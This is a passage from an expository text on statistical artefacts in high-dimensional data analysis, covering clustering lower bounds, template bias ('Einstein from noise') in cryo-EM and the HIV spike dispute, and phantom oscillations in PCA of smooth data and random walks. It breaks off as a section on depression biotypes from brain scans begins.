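But an exact search is not feasible for large data sets. Fast methods that first reduce the dimensions, as PCA does, need Δ² to exceed about √(NK²/P). For a fixed number of groups, this is the BBP threshold again. A fast method therefore needs roughly K/ln K times as many points as an exact search, or about 22 times as many with 100 groups.

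The evidence that no fast method can do better comes from low-degree polynomials, which are sums of products of entries in the data table, with a limited number of factors in each product. *Computational lower bounds in latent models* (2025) proves that these polynomials fail below the BBP threshold when there are fewer than about √P groups. With more groups than that, fast methods need Δ² of about √N. At that separation, an analyst can find the groups by comparing distances between points. The squared distance between two points in the same group is about 2N, with a chance variation of about 2.8√N, and for points in different groups it is larger by Δ² on average.

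Many fast algorithms do no better than low-degree polynomials, and a well-known conjecture held that none could for a broad class of problems. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) disproved the conjecture's standard form. Mao built networks in which every small set of possible links looks exactly like independent coin tosses, so low-degree polynomials can't distinguish them from random networks, but a fast algebraic test can, even after a small share of the links is replaced at random. The construction relies on error-correcting codes, and nobody has found comparable hidden algebraic structure in ordinary clusters. The failure of low-degree polynomials is still strong evidence, though not proof, that a clustering problem is hard.

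### More groups than dimensions

PCA can fail completely when there are more groups than dimensions. If four equal groups lie in a plane to the north, south, east and west of the origin, the variance is the same in every direction, so PCA cannot reveal the groups, however many points there are and however far apart the groups are. The same happens with 2N groups in N dimensions, two on each axis.

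PCA uses averages of products of two measurements. Other methods can use products of three or more, but the centres can be placed so that the groups are hidden from these methods too. In *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension* (October 2026), Carpentier and Verzelen arranged the centres according to an error-correcting code. All averages of products up to a chosen order then match those of coin tosses, and this order can be higher when there are more groups.

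A month later Carpentier and Verzelen worked out the case of centres at random positions. The useful products have m factors, where m is the smallest whole number for which N^(m/2) is at least K. If the groups are only slightly farther apart than an exact search would require, low-degree polynomials need about

K² N^(m/2)

points. That many are also enough, except when K is very close to N^(m/2) itself. For 316 groups in 100 dimensions, m is 3 and the formula gives about 100 million points. An exact search would need only about 5,500, or 17 per group. These are orders of magnitude, because the theorem leaves out slowly growing factors. But the gap between them is so wide that a data set could contain hundreds of real groups that no known fast method would find.

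### Models that can answer "one group"

The network scientist Tiago Peixoto has argued that researchers who want to draw conclusions about how a network formed should fit a generative model, an explicit recipe for producing networks, rather than maximise modularity. He recommends treating the number of groups as unknown, so that the model can return a single group when extra groups don't explain the links well enough to justify the added complexity.

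On a network without communities, the method of Decelle and colleagues gives every node equal probabilities for all groups. It does this by averaging over all possible assignments, weighted by their probability. The best division of a random network looks like two communities, but many other divisions fit almost as well and group the nodes differently, so they cancel out in the average. To choose the number of groups, K, Decelle and colleagues run the method with several values and stop where more groups no longer improve the fit.

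Modularity can also hide real groups. McDiarmid and Skerman prove that the division with the highest modularity never splits a separate part of the network that has fewer than √(2L) links. In a network with L = 20,000 links, this limit is 200. Two dense groups of 99 links each, with one link between them and none to the rest of the network, would always end up as one community.

The groups that a generative model finds depend on its assumptions. When Decelle and colleagues applied theirs to a karate club that had split into two factions, they found two solutions for K = 2. One was the actual split, and the other, which fitted better, separated members with many ties from members with few. The model assumes that all members of a group have the same expected number of ties, so it could account for differences in popularity only by putting popular and less popular members in separate groups.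 Four groups fitted better still, dividing each faction into popular and less popular members.

Methods that only describe a network also have a legitimate use. An engineer who wants to spread a network over several servers needs a division with few links between the parts, and such a division works just as well if the network is random. Hennig's distinction between constructive and realist aims applies here too. The null model matters only when someone claims that the communities are real.

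Descriptive communities can also be a starting point for further tests. McDiarmid and Skerman mention a study that used Louvain to group about 3,000 blogs on climate change by their links and then compared the language of the groups. Louvain used only the links, so a clear difference in language would be separate evidence that the groups are meaningful.

With enough links per node, the descriptive and realist answers can coincide. McDiarmid and Skerman report that if the average degree grows without limit while the ratio of c_in to c_out stays fixed above 1, the division with the highest modularity matches the planted groups for all but a vanishing share of nodes. This guarantee applies to groups of equal size and density. In one of their examples, with three groups of very different densities, merging two of the groups raises modularity from 0.30 to 0.34, so the division with the highest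 modularity is wrong however large the network is.

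## Noise images that average to the expected picture

The searches described so far fit one direction or one division to a whole data set, and the false patterns they produce fade as the number of points per dimension grows. When a method makes a separate choice for every data point, more data can make a false pattern clearer. The best-known case comes from cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), which biologists use to find the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

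A cryo-EM sample is a thin film of ice that holds many copies of the same molecule, each facing a different way. A strong electron beam would destroy the molecules, so the microscope uses a very low dose, which makes every image extremely noisy (TU Delft, *Single-Particle Analysis*). Software searches the images for molecules and cuts out a small box around each one, a step called particle picking. It then shifts and rotates the boxes until they line up, averages them to reduce the noise, and combines views from different sides into a three-dimensional map. A typical experiment has a few million boxes, and the map has about as many unknown values (Romanov, Bendory and Ordentlich, *Multi-reference alignment in high dimensions*).

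### A portrait from noise

To line up the boxes, the software often uses a template, a picture of what the researcher expects to see. Suppose the boxes contain only noise and the template is a portrait of Albert Einstein. The software shifts each noise image to the position where it best matches the portrait, then averages the shifted images. The average looks like Einstein, an effect now known as "Einstein from noise". *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with the microscopist Helen Saibil, reproduces an example that Maxim Shatsky and colleagues made in 2009 from 1,000 noise images.

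It arises because the software takes the best of many matches. Treat the template as an arrow x of length 1 in N dimensions, one per pixel, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 1 in every pixel. The match at a given shift is the projection of the shifted noise image on x. For a shift chosen in advance, this is zero on average. But suppose the software compares two shifts, with matches a and b, and keeps the larger:

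max(a, b) = ½(a + b) + ½|a − b|.

Over many images, the first term averages to zero, but the second has a positive average because it is never negative. If a and b are independent, that average is 0.56 standard deviations. With N independent shifts, the average grows roughly as √(2 ln N). It is 3.85 standard deviations for a portrait of 100 by 100 pixels with 10,000 possible shifts.

Nobody could see this bias in a single image. The whole noise image is an arrow about 100 long, so its overlap with the portrait is only 0.04. But every image contributes about 3.85 in the direction of the portrait, while the rest of the noise points in a different direction each time and averages out. After averaging P images, the remaining noise has a length of about √(N/P), or 1/√α. If m is the average best match, the overlap between the average and the portrait is therefore about

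m/√(m² + 1/α).

| Noise images | α | Overlap with a 10,000-pixel template |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.997 |

These figures are somewhat too high for a real portrait, because neighbouring shifts of a smooth picture give similar matches and so the software has fewer independent choices.

When PCA or Hebbian learning is applied to noise, all the points share one direction with N adjustable components, and the effect on each point shrinks as 1/√α. Here each image has its own adjustable shift, so m stays the same however many images the researcher collects.

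### What the average converges to

Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, analysed the average by treating a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, or strength, and a phase, which sets the position of its crests. They proved that for a fixed number of pixels, the phases of the average converge to those of the template as the number of noise images, P, grows, and the mean squared phase error falls as 1/P. The magnitudes do not vanish, but they need not be proportional to the template's. Since the phases largely determine where edges and outlines lie, the average can be recognisable even if its shading is wrong.

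With many pixels the result is more exact. For large P and N, the mean squared phase error of wave k is about

1/(4 P |Xₖ|² ln N),

where |Xₖ|² is the wave's share of the template's total squared strength. Strong waves therefore settle first. If all waves are equally strong, each share is 1/N and the error becomes 1/(4α ln N). For 10,000 pixels, this is a typical error of about 9° at α = 1 and 3° at α = 10. The magnitudes also become right, apart from a common factor of √(2 ln N), so the average converges to a brighter or dimmer copy of the template.

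More pixels give the researcher more shifts to choose from, which slowly increases the bias. But they also add noise, so the researcher needs more images before the template shows clearly.

The theorem for many pixels requires that shifted copies of the template hardly resemble one another and that no single wave dominates. Balanov and colleagues illustrated this with a picture of the letter A and 100,000 noise images. When they widened the blank margin around the letter, its waves became more equal in strength and the average matched the template better. In the theorem, P also grows without limit before N does. Balanov and colleagues leave the case of fixed α open, so the overlaps in the table come from a rough calculation, not the theorem.

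The argument with two shifts works for any noise with mean zero, even if it isn't Gaussian. Balanov and colleagues used it to prove that the average always correlates positively with the template. However, the phases may not converge fully. In simulations with 8-pixel signals and two kinds of independent non-Gaussian noise, the phase error eventually stopped falling. With 1,024 pixels, it fell as 1/P again.

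### Clusters that resemble their starting centres

Clustering has the same weakness when the analyst chooses the starting centres. In *Confirmation Bias in Gaussian Mixture Models*, Balanov, Bendory and Huleihel (2024) used portraits of 12 mathematicians as the starting centres and generated two million noise images of 100 by 100 pixels. After a single round of K-means, the averages of the 12 groups looked like the 12 mathematicians. One round of expectation-maximisation, which weights each image by its probability of belonging to each group, also produced averages that looked like them.

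When K-means groups pure-noise images using portraits as the starting centres, the average of each group provably correlates positively with its own starting portrait, and this bias tends to grow as the portraits become more distinct. With two portraits, x₁ and x₂, K-means puts an image in the first group if its projection on x₁ − x₂ is positive. The average of that group therefore points along x₁ − x₂ and looks like the first portrait combined with a negative of the second. If the two portraits are uncorrelated, the average's correlation with the first is 0.71. For K uncorrelated portraits, the correlation is √(1 − 1/K), or 0.96 for 12 portraits.

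The experiment had 200 images per pixel, so by the 1/√α law, a K-means search for the best division of such a cloud would move the points by only about 0.07 standard deviations. But if a round cloud is cut in half along any direction, the average of each half lies 0.80 standard deviations from the centre, and this distance doesn't shrink with more data. With plenty of data, all the cuts are almost equally good, so the starting centres determine which one the analyst gets. With two centres and unlimited data, a second round of K-means would cut the cloud along the same plane, so repeating the procedure wouldn't remove the bias.

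### The dispute over the HIV envelope

In 2013 Einstein from noise became the subject of a public dispute about the envelope spike of HIV. The virus uses this protein complex, the only target for neutralising antibodies, to enter cells, so its shape matters for vaccine design. In *Subunit organization of the membrane-bound HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* (2012), Youdong Mao, Joseph Sodroski and colleagues had described the spike as a cage around an empty space. The resolution was about 11 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In 2013 they published another structure in *PNAS*, also with a central cavity.

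Richard Henderson, Marin van Heel and Sriram Subramaniam responded with criticism in the same journal. Henderson put "Einstein from noise" in his title, and van Heel called his article "Finding trimeric HIV-1 envelope glycoproteins in random noise". Subramaniam's own group was about to publish a different structure. According to Balanov and colleagues, the main question in the debate was whether the images contained the protein or only noise.

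Mao's group replied that their structures were valid, and Mao, Castillo-Menendez and Sodroski (2013) defended the method at greater length in *Dual-target function validation of single-particle selection from low-contrast cryo-electron micrographs*. They agreed that picking boxes with a template lets in noise that happens to match it, but argued that a sufficiently different second procedure would not reproduce the accidental match. They used maximum-likelihood alignment, which considers all possible positions of each image, weights them by probability, and can start from a featureless blob instead of a template.

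To test this, they searched 200 simulated pictures of pure noise for the HIV spike. From each picture they kept the best 20 to 25 boxes out of almost 15 million possible positions. The plain average of the 4,485 boxes closely resembled the spike. The maximum-likelihood alignment removed all trace of it, even when they used that average as the starting image. They got the same result with 4,591 boxes from real images of ice without protein. They also simulated noisy images of an influenza protein and used the HIV spike to pick the boxes. The final averages showed either the influenza protein or a blank.

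These tests are good evidence that the second procedure can remove a template's influence, but they don't show that it always will. If software keeps the 1% of noise boxes that best match a template, their average projection on it is 2.7 standard deviations, even if nobody shifts them afterwards. The boxes then share a real feature, which any later procedure that looks for common features might find. *Quantification of Model Bias Underlying the Phenomenon of "Einstein from Noise"* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of selection and, according to Balanov and colleagues, reports a sharp transition that depends on the numbers of images, pixels and selected images. *Structure from Noise* (2025) covers picking followed by a separate clustering step. Balanov and colleagues report that the final averages carry a strong imprint of the templates, although the boxes contain only noise.

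Tests on other images also could not show that the original HIV images contained the protein. The most important evidence on the cavity came from new structures. In *Prefusion structure of trimeric HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein determined by cryo-electron microscopy* (Bartesaghi, Merk and colleagues, 2013), Subramaniam's group reported a structure at about 6 ångströms with three helices at the core. Two papers from another collaboration described similar structures at about the same time, and some scientists called for the retraction of the *PNAS* paper, as Grant reported in *HIV Structural Studies Undermine Prior Work*.

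Physics Today's *Structure of important HIV protein disputed* (2013) cautioned that the disagreement might come from the way each group had engineered its molecules. Mao's group had imaged the uncleaved spike, which an enzyme has not yet cut into its final parts. But later images of a stable uncleaved spike, at a resolution of 20 ångströms, also showed a compact shape close to the native one. The cavity in the Mao group's structure is therefore probably an error. The new structures do not establish how it arose, and template bias is only one possible explanation.

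A bad map can also come from real molecules. In *Serious issues with cryo-EM structures of human prothrombinase*, Huntington, Faille and Ustok (2025) suspected Einstein from noise in a published map of a blood-clotting complex, because the map lacked the features expected at its stated resolution and the sample seemed far too dilute. They estimated that collecting the reported 330,317 particles would have required imaging 7.3 million holes in the sample grid, and when they repeated the preparation, the images looked empty. They asked the original group for the raw images, which appeared on a public server 10 days later. The images did contain particles, so the map was not made from noise. Huntington and colleagues still found the map much too poor to support the contacts between proteins described in the original paper.

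### How many images a real molecule needs

The bias that produces Einstein from noise also limits how well software can align images of a real molecule. Romanov and colleagues studied a simplified problem in which each image is a shifted copy of an unknown signal plus noise. The signal has a variance of 1 per pixel and the noise has a variance of σ². Suppose for a moment that the analyst knows the signal and only needs to find the shift. At the correct shift the match is about √N/σ standard deviations of the noise, while the best of the wrong shifts reaches about √(2 ln N) by chance. The correct shift wins if

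σ² < N/(2 ln N).

For 10,000 pixels, the limit is σ = 23. Romanov and colleagues proved that when N is large, the analyst can find almost every shift below this limit and almost none above it.

When the noise is below the threshold, estimating an unknown signal takes about as many images whether or not the shifts are known. Reducing the mean squared error to a small fraction ε of the signal's variance takes about σ²/ε images. With 10,000 pixels and an error of 1%, that is about 10,000 images for σ = 10 and 40,000 for σ = 20. The procedure used in the proof would take far too long to run, but in simulations expectation-maximisation came close to the same accuracy when the noise was well below the threshold.

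Above the threshold, aligning and averaging fails because most of the chosen shifts are wrong. The analyst has to use quantities that don't depend on the shifts. The average brightness is one, but it contains almost no information about the signal. Averages of products of two pixels a fixed distance apart give the magnitudes of the waves but not their phases. Averages of products of three pixels are enough to determine a typical signal. When σ is large, the noise in a product of three pixels has a variance of about σ⁶, so averaging it down to a given level takes a number of images proportional to σ⁶.

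Suppose a laboratory needs 100,000 images for one protein and then studies another with half the contrast, which has the same effect as doubling σ. Under the σ² law it would need 400,000 images, but under the σ⁶ law it would need 6.4 million. If the second protein had a tenth of the contrast, the numbers would be 10 million and 100 billion.

The σ⁶ law holds for a fixed number of pixels and very strong noise. Romanov and colleagues proved a different lower bound for the case where the number of pixels, N, also grows. If r = N/(σ² ln N) is below 1, the number of images must grow at least as fast as N^(2−r), so the number of images per pixel must also rise. These results are for shifts of a one-dimensional signal. Cryo-EM also involves unknown rotations in three dimensions, and each image is a flat projection of the molecule.

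### Independent halves

The standard safeguard is to split the boxes into two halves, build a map from each half separately, and compare the maps. If the software has fitted noise in one half, the same false detail is unlikely to appear in the other. Researchers calculate the correlation between the two maps at each level of detail and usually take the resolution to be the point where the correlation falls to 0.143. If the errors in the two halves are independent, a map from all the data has a correlation of 0.5 with the true structure at that point.

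This check fails if both halves depend on the same template. Suppose a researcher splits 10,000 noise images of 10,000 pixels into two halves and aligns both to the same portrait. By the rough calculation above, the two averages have a correlation of 0.88, although neither contains any signal. With 100,000 images, the correlation rises to 0.99. Giving each half its own starting model avoids this, but only if the split comes early enough. If the researcher picks all the boxes with one template before dividing them, both halves are already biased toward that template.

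Splitting also leaves fewer images for each map, which makes the alignment less accurate. *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* (Chen, McMullan and colleagues, 2013) noted that researchers were reluctant to use the main safeguards against overfitting because these gave lower estimates of resolution. It proposed a test in which the researcher replaces the fine detail in the images with noise and processes them again. Any fine detail in the new map must come from overfitting. The test leaves the coarse detail unchanged, so it can't rule out that the overall shape came from a template.

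The researcher can also use a less detailed template. Balanov and colleagues recommend smooth templates because fine detail strengthens the bias. A featureless blob may be enough for picking particles. In simulations by Mao and colleagues, using a blob to pick the influenza protein gave no false picks at signal-to-noise ratios down to 0.005, and only about 2% false picks at 0.001. At the lowest ratios, the blob gave fewer false picks than the detailed HIV template and centred the boxes better.

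## Oscillations that principal components show in smooth data

PCA of smooth measurements, such as brain recordings and geographic maps, often returns wave-shaped components even when nothing in the data oscillates. These waves are the directions in which the data really vary most, so they become clearer with more data and would still appear with unlimited data. The portrait of Einstein also sharpened with more noise images, but in that case the method was fitting noise.

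Shinn named these oscillations in a 2023 paper, *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. They arise under either of two common conditions, when neighbouring values resemble each other or when the same response comes slightly earlier in some recordings than in others. In a commentary on Shinn's paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) note that slow change over time and space is nearly universal, so most data sets are susceptible to the effect.

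### Why smooth data give waves

Suppose each data point is a recording of N values in time order, and the covariance c(d) of two values depends only on the number of steps d between them. In smooth data, c(d) is large for neighbouring values and decreases as d grows.

A principal component is a direction that the covariance matrix rescales without changing its shape. Multiplying a direction by this matrix replaces each of its values with a weighted sum of the values around it, with c(d) as the weights. This changes most shapes. But for a wave, the values d steps before and after any point add up to

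cos(ω(t − d)) + cos(ω(t + d)) = 2 cos(ωd) cos(ωt),

which is the same wave again, multiplied by a constant. Waves are therefore principal components, and the variance along a wave of frequency ω is

S(ω) = c(0) + 2 Σ c(d) cos(ωd), summed over d = 1, 2, 3, …

For a slow wave, cos(ωd) stays close to 1 over the distances at which values are still correlated, so the terms add up, while for a fast wave they largely cancel. The slowest waves therefore come first among the principal components.

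The argument is exact if the end of the recording joins its beginning, and approximate for an ordinary recording much longer than the time over which its values are correlated. The argument also applies to maps. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) links principal components to waves on regular grids of any dimension, provided all positions on the grid are statistically alike.

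Suppose each recording has 100 values, and each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise. This process has no built-in cycle. By the formula, the overall level of the recording accounts for 19% of the variance, the sine and cosine waves with one cycle per recording together account for 28%, and those with two cycles account for 16%. These five components hold 63% of the variance, compared with 5% for any five directions in independent noise. Collecting more recordings only brings the measured shares closer to these values. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the problem either, because they have the same covariance, so the waves account for just as much of their variance.

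The waves summarise the covariance correctly. A few slow waves reproduce a smooth curve well, which makes them useful for compression, and Dyer and Kording recall that PCA of natural images gave such waves as early as 1992. But the waves are not evidence that the recordings contain a rhythm. In the example, each recording mixes waves of many frequencies with random heights, and S(ω) falls steadily as frequency increases. A real oscillation would give one frequency more variance than the frequencies just below and above it.

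We can't tell from the components alone what produced them. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with three data sets that have the same principal components: a single bell-shaped cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. They also warn that jPCA, a method neuroscientists use to look for rotations in brain activity, can find rotations that do not exist.

### Responses slightly out of step

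Small differences in timing produce waves in another way. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, work through a simple case in which all neurons give the same bell-shaped response z(t), but neuron i has strength aᵢ and is early by a small time τᵢ. Its activity is

yᵢ(t) = aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t),

where z′ is the rate of change of z. This is the start of a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its successive derivatives. Without the shifts, one component would describe all the neurons. With them, a second component appears that looks like z′. Since z rises and then falls, z′ has a hump followed by a trough. The next term of the expansion adds a third component with two humps and a trough between them. The series looks like waves of increasing frequency, although each neuron responded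 only once.

Under the same approximation, the second component has σ²/(2s²) times the variance of the first, where s is the width of the response and σ is the standard deviation of the shifts, provided the shifts are unrelated to the strengths. If the width is 100 milliseconds and the standard deviation is 50 milliseconds, the ratio is one eighth. It does not depend on the number of neurons.

Kobak and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and pressed a button to report which had the higher frequency. In the activity of 832 prefrontal cortex neurons, Kobak and colleagues found several components related to the monkey's decision. The second and third closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. The data came from many separate sessions, in which the onset of a response could easily vary by tenths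 of a second, so Kobak and colleagues consider these two components likely artefacts.

However, a real sequence, in which some neurons always fire before others, would give the same result. The formula is the same whether or not the delays τᵢ are properties of the neurons. To check whether they are, an analyst could estimate each neuron's delay separately from two halves of its trials, ideally from different sessions. Real delays would agree between the halves.

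Large shifts produce oscillations through the first mechanism. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) built a pattern from 50 random heights, each held for five steps. He made 1,000 copies and shifted each by a random amount, wrapping the end round to the start. PCA returned sine and cosine waves. The random shifts make all positions statistically alike, so the covariance between two positions depends only on the distance between them, even though every copy contains the same irregular pattern.

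Some analysts recognise the problem. *How does neural activity encode spontaneous motor behavior in zebrafish larvae?* (2020) describes a version of PCA that averaged the recordings first, and its third and fourth components looked like sine waves. The paper attributed them to small time offsets and used another version instead.

### A random walk that seems to know where it is going

Waves also appear when the data points are successive positions of one moving object. In a random walk in N dimensions, each position is the previous one plus a random step:

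xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, calculated the principal components of a random walk of P steps in N dimensions, where N is much larger than P. Random steps in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. If each step has length 1, the dot product of two positions is therefore close to the number of steps they share, which is the number taken to reach the earlier position. The table of these dot products determines the shape of the components over time, and it is almost the same for every such walk.

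To find these shapes, it helps to look at the inverse of the table. Apart from corrections at the two ends, the inverse doubles each value in a sequence and subtracts its two neighbours. Applied to a wave cos(ωt), this gives 2(1 − cos ω) cos(ωt), the same wave on a different scale. The table itself does the reverse, so the variance along the wave is proportional to

1/(2(1 − cos ω)),

or about 1/ω² for slow waves. After subtracting the average position, the waves that fit the walk have ω = πk/P, which means k half-cycles from start to finish. Their variances fall as 1/k², and because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the k-th component takes a share of

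6/(π²k²).

The first component explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The first 12 together explain 95%, although the random walk has no preferred direction.

Along the first component, the walk follows half a cosine wave, moving steadily from one side to the other. Along the second, it follows a full cosine wave, going out and coming back. Since cos 2θ = 2 cos²θ − 1, the second component plotted against the first is a parabola, and the third against the first is an S-shaped curve. These are Lissajous curves, which are traced by combining two vibrations. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched these curves very closely. The steps only need to have mean zero and spread over many more dimensions than there are steps, so they don't have to be normally distributed.

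Random walks can look structured in fewer dimensions too. *The purposeful drunkard*, a blog post, plots the first two principal components of random walks in 5, 25, 100 and 500 dimensions. The 5-dimensional walk still looks random, but the 25-dimensional one, with 250 points, already looks suspiciously regular, and the 500-dimensional one seems to follow a deliberate path. A commenter adds that the first component tends to hold at least 61% of the variance, whatever the numbers of steps and dimensions. This is right on average, because a half cosine wave fixed in advance would already account for 61% of the average variance, and PCA, which chooses its component after seeing the walk, does at least as well. The ratio α therefore matters little here. Taking more steps does not remove the misleading pattern, and adding dimensions makes the curves smoother.

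The post describes a case in which this effect misled its author and a colleague. They were studying a neural network with a sampler, a program that wanders randomly among possible settings of the network. The top two components showed a neat curve, and they decided that the sampler must be drifting in some hidden direction, although all their other measurements were stable. The post also mentions people who interpreted such a curve across a network's layers as two behaviours, one that grows with depth and one that peaks in the middle layers, although a random walk would produce a parabola that looks the same.

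Researchers who study how networks learn had already seen these curves. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (2020) recounts that a 2016 paper applied PCA to snapshots of a network's weights during training and found oscillations that its author could not easily explain. Later work noted that the first two components held most of the variance, but the first two components of a random walk also hold 76% of its variance.

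### Real movement in the same picture

Training moves a network in a direction, so some of the structure in these pictures can be real. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared two trained image classifiers with their theory, the variances of the principal components resembled those of a random walk with drift, where the same push is added to every step. In a long enough walk, the first component points along the drift, and the others behave like those of a walk without drift.

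A longer run helps to reveal a drift. Suppose the drift per step is a tenth as long as a random step. After 200 steps, the drift contributes as much variance as all the random movement together, and after 2,000 steps it contributes ten times as much. The first component then grows in nearly a straight line instead of levelling off at both ends like a half cosine. A second run from the same starting point provides another check. It should move along the old first component again if the runs share a drift, but hardly at all if the walk was random, because that component is only one of N directions.

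A researcher who replied to *the purposeful drunkard* warns against dismissing every Lissajous curve. The researcher argues that if a process develops in stages, the first principal component tends to track how far the development has progressed. The second component then reverses near the midpoint of the development, which may be far from the midpoint in time. The researcher reports seeing this in a few systems but had only a partial proof.

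In a random walk with steps of steady size, the second component reverses direction halfway through the recording. An early reversal therefore suggests that much of the change happened early. But it doesn't establish distinct stages, because the component also reverses early in a random walk whose steps shrink over time. Stronger evidence of stages would be a separate measurement that changes at the same moment, such as a test of a skill that the network is acquiring.

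### Waves on genetic maps

People and animals tend to find mates nearby, so neighbouring populations are genetically similar and the similarity fades with distance. The 1994 book *The History and Geography of Human Genes* applied PCA to genetic data and found periodic patterns, and in 2008 Novembre and Stephens explained such patterns by local similarity alone. Researchers may mistake the peaks and troughs on a map for traces of ancient migrations.

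Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, simulated 100 local populations in a line that exchanged migrants only with their neighbours. The principal components were waves, each with a higher frequency than the last. They then included the decline in similarity with distance in the model's noise, so that the components accounted for only the remaining variation. As they increased the assumed range of the similarity, the waves flattened one after another, starting with the third component, until none remained.

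The waves can also hide real structure. When Frichot and colleagues put a barrier in the middle of the line, ordinary PCA still arranged the populations in a horseshoe, and the barrier appeared only as a break in the first component, whereas the corrected method showed two separate clusters. In data from 418 people in 27 Asian populations, with 10,664 genetic markers each, PCA again gave a continuous horseshoe, but the corrected method showed a gap between Central and East Asia, with the Uyghur and Hazara samples in between.

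The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Frichot and colleagues chose the range of the similarity with a statistic that measures how well groups separate. A fair comparison would choose the range the same way in simulated populations without a barrier. But a second method found the same two clusters, which makes the gap more credible.

### Surrogate data with the same smoothness

As with correlated noise, an ordinary permutation test does not protect against spurious oscillations, because shuffling the values in time destroys the smoothness along with any rhythm. The null model has to be as smooth as the data, just as a null model for testing clusters has to match the data's covariance.

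One way to build such surrogate data is to split each series into waves, keep their strengths, and scramble their phases. *Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings* describes this method for electrode signals. Each surrogate series is as smooth as the original but rises and falls at different times. *Data-driven denoising in spinal cord fMRI with principal component analysis* uses a refined version that also preserves the distribution of the values. The paper makes 50 surrogates of every series, assembles them into 500 artificial data sets, and compares the real data's eigenvalues with the surrogates' to decide how many components to keep.

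If an eigenvalue of the real data exceeds those of the surrogates, the series vary together more than their smoothness would produce by chance. They don't necessarily oscillate, since they might share a single bump, a slow drift or the effect of breathing. The series may also oscillate even if no eigenvalue exceeds those of the surrogates. Scrambling the phases preserves the strength of every frequency, so any real oscillation in a series is also present in its surrogate.

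A test for a rhythm needs surrogates that are smooth but favour no frequency, such as simulated series in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus noise. If the data have more variance at one frequency than the surrogates do, that is evidence against this particular model of smoothness. The extra variance could come from a rhythm, but it could also come from a filter that favours a band of frequencies, so the surrogates have to go through the same processing as the data.

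Neither kind of surrogate accounts for small shifts in timing. Scrambling each neuron's phases separately breaks up the response the neurons share, so components shaped like that response's derivatives would stand out from the surrogates and seem genuine. A suitable null model gives every simulated neuron the same response with a realistic random delay. If the real components look no different from the simulated ones, the data provide no evidence of more than one response.

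A comparison condition can partly replace surrogates. *Intrinsic macroscale oscillatory modes driving long range functional connectivity*, a study of rat brains, used PCA because it doesn't assume that the components oscillate, but smooth data give waves even without that assumption. The study's comparison with deeply anaesthetised rats is more useful. After the same filtering, their brains showed no particular spatial pattern apart from very slow fluctuations everywhere at once. The filter alone therefore didn't create the patterns, although anaesthesia may also have changed the natural smoothness of the signals.

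The shape of a component can be evidence against smoothness as the explanation. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) examines a neural network that learned to predict properties of atomic nuclei. The paper considers phantom oscillations, which usually have one frequency per component, with slower waves accounting for more variance. But the first two components of the network's internal representation of the proton number separated even numbers from odd ones. Similarity between neighbouring numbers can't explain this, because an even-odd split puts every number on the opposite side from its neighbours.

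## Subtypes of depression found from brain scans

Doctors diagnose major depression when a patient has at least five of nine symptoms. According to the review *Dimensional Neuroimaging Endophenotypes*, 227 different combinations qualify, and two patients can share only one symptom. Many researchers therefore suspect that the diagnosis covers several illnesses, which might need different treatments.

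In *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016) reported four subtypes of depression, which they called biotypes. Their paper was the most cited on the subject since 2010, according to the survey *Functional magnetic resonance imaging of depression*. But when a Dutch team ran the same kind of analysis on other patients, it found even stronger correlations that chance alone could have produced.

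### From brain scans to four biotypes

Functional MRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Drysdale and colleagues used scans of people at rest. They divided the brain into 258 small regions and calculated how closely the signals of each pair rose and fell together, called the pair's functional connectivity. This gave about 33,000 connectivity values per person. The full study included 1,188 people, but the search for subtypes used 220 patients from two sites, all of whom were depressed at the time and had already tried at least two drugs that didn't help. With one dimension per connectivity value, there were about 0.007 patients per dimension.

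The team wanted subtypes related to symptoms, so they used doctors' ratings of 17 symptoms to narrow the data down. They first kept the connectivity values that correlated with at least one symptom at P < 0.005. Up to about 2,700 of the 33,000 values would pass that threshold by chance alone, which is too many for the next step. The corresponding author later explained that the team had kept roughly 178 values, about 80% of the number of patients.

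The next step was canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the best-correlated combinations of two sets of measurements. If xᵢ holds the selected connectivity values of patient i and yᵢ holds the patient's symptom ratings, CCA chooses weights w and v to maximise the correlation between

w · xᵢ and v · yᵢ

across patients. It then looks for another pair of combinations, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. One pair linked connections between the frontal lobes and deeper regions to loss of pleasure and slowed movement. Another linked mainly limbic connections, which are involved in emotion, to anxiety and insomnia. Drysdale and colleagues give the squared correlations as 0.91 and 0.95.

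Each patient now had two brain scores and could be plotted as a point in a plane. The team grouped the points by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every patient as a separate group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. They settled on four groups, partly because four gave the highest ratio of variance between groups to variance within them. Each group contained between 20% and 34% of the patients.

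### The evidence for the biotypes

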